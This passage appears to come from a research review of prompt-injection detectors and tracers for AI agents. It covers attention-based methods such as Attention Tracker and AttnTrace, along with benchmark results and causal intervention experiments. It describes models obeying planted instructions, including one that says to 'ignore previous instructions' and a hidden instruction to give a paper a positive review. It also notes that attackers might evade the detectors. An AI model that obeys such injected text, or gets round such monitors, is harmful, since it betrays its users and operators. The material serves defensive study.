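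They also compared whole sets of weights by cosine similarity, where 0 means unrelated patterns. Two sets calculated from different random samples of the AgentDojo training prompts had an average similarity of 0.80, but the similarity between AgentDojo's weights and those from any other dataset was at most 0.17. Attacks on these agents therefore seem to affect the heads differently, not just in the same way with more noise.

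These results come from 51 AgentDojo samples, 25 from banking and 26 from Slack, which Kawasaki and Lee divided between training and testing. When they resampled the training prompts, about a quarter of the heads did not reliably keep the same sign, so Kawasaki and Lee do not interpret individual heads. The AUROC was 0.94, with a range of about 0.84 to 1.00 when they resampled the test prompts. That range does not include the uncertainty from training on so few prompts.

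The 0.94 may not depend on attention either. An ordinary classifier that reads the vector at the last token scored 0.91 on AgentDojo when trained on it, but only 0.54 to 0.59 when trained on any of the other three datasets. Both classifiers could have learned something specific to these two environments, such as how a bank statement looks with an extra sentence inserted.

### Detecting an injection and detecting its influence

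A prompt-injection detector can look for presence, meaning that the prompt contains an injected instruction, or influence, meaning that the instruction is shaping the model's response. Gupta and Tembey tested whether different internal signals track presence or influence. Both work for Operant AI, another security company, though none of the five methods they compared is their own.

Two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, received 2,000 attacks each and 1,000 harmless prompts in the same format. GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether each response did what the attacker wanted. Qwen obeyed 800 of the attacks and Gemma obeyed 569.

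The comparison includes Attention Tracker, Dong and colleagues' probe for injections, and three adapted methods. PIShield is a classifier trained to tell clean prompts from injected ones using the model's internal vector at the last token. J-Lens translates internal vectors into words the model could be about to write, and looks for words such as *fake* and *injection*. Role Confusion measures how closely the model's internal representation of the untrusted text resembles that of a system message. The table gives each method's AUROC for telling attacks from the harmless prompts, with successful and failed attacks scored separately.

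| Method | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Dong and colleagues' probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role Confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker was much better than PIShield at recognising successful attacks but worse at recognising failed ones. Their AUROCs over all of Qwen's attacks were almost identical, at 0.794 and 0.793, which could make the detectors look interchangeable. Each combined AUROC is an average weighted by the number of successful and failed attacks, so Attention Tracker's is 0.4 × 0.949 + 0.6 × 0.691. If only 5% of attacks had succeeded, with the same AUROC in each group, the combined AUROCs would be 0.70 for Attention Tracker and 0.88 for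 PIShield.

Gupta and Tembey's explanation is that a blatant injection is easy for the model to recognise, which also makes it easy to refuse. Methods that look for the presence of an attack therefore do best on attacks that fail. To obey an injection, on the other hand, the model has to use information from the untrusted text when it starts its response, and Attention Tracker measures attention at exactly that point. (Dong and colleagues' agent likewise often named a risk and then failed to act safely.)

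This is a reasonable explanation, but the successful and failed attacks also differed in other ways, possibly including wording, length and type. Gupta and Tembey had replaced some failed attacks with successful versions, which added a sentence telling the model to treat the embedded instruction as the controlling request. These versions make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma but only 53 of the 800 on Qwen. Attention Tracker's advantage on successful attacks was about 0.25 in both models, so the added sentence is probably not the main reason for it, though the other differences could be.

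The better kind of detector depends on how a security team uses its flags. The team needs to catch the injections that work if it wants to keep an agent from sending money to an attacker, but it also wants to know about the ones that failed if it is trying to find out who is planting instructions in its customers' inboxes.

### Why the two studies disagree

Kawasaki and Lee counted an injection as an attack whether or not the model obeyed it. Gupta and Tembey's results suggest that Attention Tracker would score poorly on a set of mostly failed attacks, and AgentDojo's injections may have failed often against the five small models. But failed attacks can't explain the whole drop, because Attention Tracker still had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.69 on them in Gupta and Tembey's test, while it scored 0.53 or less on AgentDojo with three of the five models.

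The format of the prompts probably matters too. Gupta and Tembey put every attack into a template that clearly labels the task and the external content, while an AgentDojo prompt contains long, structured tool output. Hung and colleagues reported that the length of the data hardly affects the focus score, but they tested much shorter texts.

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, ran Attention Tracker on contexts averaging more than 11,000 words and counted only attacks that had succeeded. The AUROC for a plainly worded injection was 0.70, and it rose to 0.95 when they first narrowed the context to the three passages that seemed to have influenced the response most. A long context can therefore make the detector miss even a successful attack. However, the AUROC was 0.98 or higher without narrowing for four of the six kinds of attack, including one that told the model to ignore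 its previous instructions.

Sorting the AgentDojo prompts by outcome and by length would show how much each contributes. Kawasaki and Lee's 51 samples are too few for that, but the full benchmark is larger.

### Tracing a bad response to the injected text

AttnTrace, the method Wang and colleagues used to narrow the context, starts from a response already known to be bad. In one of their examples, a research paper contained a hidden instruction to give it a positive review, and GPT-4o-mini followed the instruction and recommended acceptance. In 36 seconds, AttnTrace divided the 18,350-word paper into 100-word passages and ranked the passage with the hidden instruction first.

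The simplest way to detect an injected passage with attention is to average the attention weights from the response's words to each passage, over all heads and layers. But most tokens in a passage get very little weight, and the important ones are often full stops. If five tokens in an injected passage have a weight of 0.02 each and the other 95 have 0.0001, the passage's average is about 0.0011. A harmless passage in which every token has 0.0012 would rank higher. AttnTrace averages only the five largest weights in each passage, which gives 0.02 for the injected passage and 0.0012 for the harmless one.

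In the four-token phishing detector, attention to the full stop was misleading because this sink's value was close to zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that in a large language model, a full stop often gathers information about its sentence. Crediting the whole passage with the attention on its full stops allows for this without implying that the punctuation itself mattered.

Another problem arises when an attacker plants the same instruction several times, because the copies split the attention. Suppose the key token of one copy contributes 3 to the softmax total and all the other tokens contribute 7. The key token then gets a weight of 0.30. With five copies, the total is 15 + 7, and each key token gets only about 0.14. Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on these weights, which is 1/m if m tokens have identical key vectors.

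AttnTrace reduces this competition by sampling:

1. It picks 40% of the passages at random and discards the rest.
2. It runs the model on this smaller context together with the bad response, and scores each remaining passage by its five largest weights.
3. It repeats this 30 times and averages the scores.

The published formula divides by 30 no matter how many samples a passage appears in, so a passage that happens to appear in 15 samples gets a higher score than an equally influential one that appears in 9. Taking more samples reduces this effect, but dividing by the number of appearances would remove it.

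*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) had earlier traced bad responses to passages in the context by scoring groups of passages on how much they raise the probability of the response. It tests each group alone, removes it from the full context, and adds it to random combinations of the other groups. With 112 passages, it would start with eight groups of 14, keep the five highest-scoring groups, split each in half, and repeat until five single passages are left.

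The table compares methods on two tasks. The attacker planted an instruction five times in a long text in MuSiQue, and five documents with false information in HotpotQA. Each method returns five passages. Precision is the share of these that the attacker planted, and recall is the share of planted passages that the method returned. AT2, from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, learns how much weight to give each attention head.

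| Method | MuSiQue, precision / recall | Seconds | HotpotQA, precision / recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 0.77 / 0.63 | 2.1 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.8 |
| AT2 | 0.87 / 0.71 | 2.6 | 0.66 / 0.66 | 1.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 / 0.13 | 192.1 | 0.27 / 0.27 | 27.1 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 / 0.77 | 4.2 | 0.77 / 0.77 | 2.1 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 / 0.77 | 403.7 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 135.3 |
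| AttnTrace | 0.99 / 0.81 | 21.7 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 8.1 |

AttnTrace's largest advantage over TracLLM is on false documents, where it scores 0.95 against 0.80. The paper's introduction describes this result as tracing malicious instructions, but the results list it under false documents. On injected instructions, AttnTrace is only slightly ahead, and the simple method of running the model on each passage alone does nearly as well. That method fails when two planted passages work only in combination, while TracLLM and AttnTrace both handle this case. Recall on MuSiQue can't reach 1 because a planted instruction sometimes runs across two passages, which leaves more than five passages to find.

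Leave-one-out does badly because removing one copy of an instruction leaves others that still produce the same response. AT2's learned head weights did better than average attention on injected instructions but worse on false documents. Wang and colleagues suspect that the important heads differ between tasks, which would fit what Kawasaki and Lee found on AgentDojo.

Wang and colleagues also removed the passages that AttnTrace identified. With three planted instructions, the attack succeeded 77% of the time before removal and 1% after. This is good evidence that AttnTrace finds the text that caused the response, but it doesn't show that the attention weights describe how the model produced that response.

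AttnTrace works even with another model's attention. Outsiders can't see GPT-5's attention weights, so Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5's responses to Llama 3.1 8B and used Llama's weights. They found 92% of the planted passages, and removing the passages AttnTrace identified lowered the attack's success rate against GPT-5 from 60% to zero. Llama's attention shows which passages are related to the response, much as the recurrent models' weights in Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiment showed which words were useful to a different classifier. This is enough for an investigator who wants to delete the malicious text, even though Llama's attention cannot be a record of GPT-5's calculation.

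AttnTrace names passages even for a harmless response, so the investigator still has to read them.

### Testing whether attention causes obedience

Several recent experiments change a model's attention or its internal vectors to see whether the response changes, with mixed results.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) studies jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get a model to comply. The wrappers drew attention away from the request by about the same amount whether the model refused or complied. Adjusting the attention of selected heads, or scaling their output up or down, had weak and inconsistent effects, but removing the heads reduced compliance. Jailbreaks differ from injections, and the attention measure was coarse, but the result is a reason not to assume that Gupta and Tembey's pattern holds for every kind of attack.

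More attention to the right text does not guarantee the right response either. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes an experiment that planted a false belief in a model about the topic of a request. Attention to the words that named the true topic rose to 2.0 to 3.4 times its normal level, but the model still went along with the false topic. That attention affected the response only when no belief had been planted. Something similar could be happening in the AgentDojo heads that shift towards the user's instruction, though nobody has tested this.

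The size of the weights was a poor guide to their effect in that experiment as well. When no belief was planted, the last few positions of the prompt accounted for only 6–8% of attention to the true topic, but in one model this share produced most of the effect. This supports Hung and colleagues' choice to look at the last token, and counts against averaging over all positions.

*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that attention matters for injections. The researchers marked each part of a prompt as trusted or untrusted, and trained a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each head's attention to each kind of text. For example, a head might put 0.40 of its attention on the user's request and 0.60 on an email. With multipliers of 1 for the request and 0.1 for the email, these weights become 0.40 and 0.06, which are then rescaled to 0.87 and 0.13.

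The rest of the model stayed the same. A language model trained to write injections succeeded up to 97% of the time against the ordinary GPT-OSS-20B and at most 10% against the version with multipliers. For Llama 3.3 70B, the success rate fell from 99% to 1%. So changing where the heads attend can stop a model from obeying injections. However, Shilov and colleagues changed heads throughout the model and note that instruction-following is spread across many heads and layers, so their result doesn't show that the few heads Attention Tracker selects are responsible.

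Those few heads could carry a signal that a detector can read but has little effect on the response. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found such a signal in Qwen2.5-7B. A probe on the model's internal vectors could distinguish commands that were instructions from commands that were just data. Editing this signal in layers 8 to 16 never changed which tool the model chose, but the same edit in layers 18 to 22 changed 82–98% of its choices. Most of the heads that Attention Tracker selects are in the early or middle layers.

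Yu and colleagues also paired AgentDojo runs that had the same user task, one in which the agent obeyed the injection and one in which it resisted. When they copied the layer-20 vector at the last token from the first run into the second, the attack succeeded 65.4% of the time. With control edits, such as inserting a random vector, it succeeded 5.6–7.5% of the time. The copied vector contains everything the model has gathered at that position, so the test locates the decision but doesn't show whether attention to the injection produced it.

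A direct test of Attention Tracker could combine these designs. It would take 200 injections that Qwen obeyed, block the attention from the last token to the injected text in the 19 heads that Gupta and Tembey's version of the detector selects, and generate the responses again. A control run would block the same attention in 19 random heads from the same layers. If the attack still succeeds 190 times with the random heads blocked but only 60 times with the selected heads blocked, the selected heads help cause the obedience. If both numbers stay near 200, the model can obey the injection without the attention that the detector measures. The focus score may still be a useful warning, but an attacker who knows how the detector works might find injections that succeed without lowering it.
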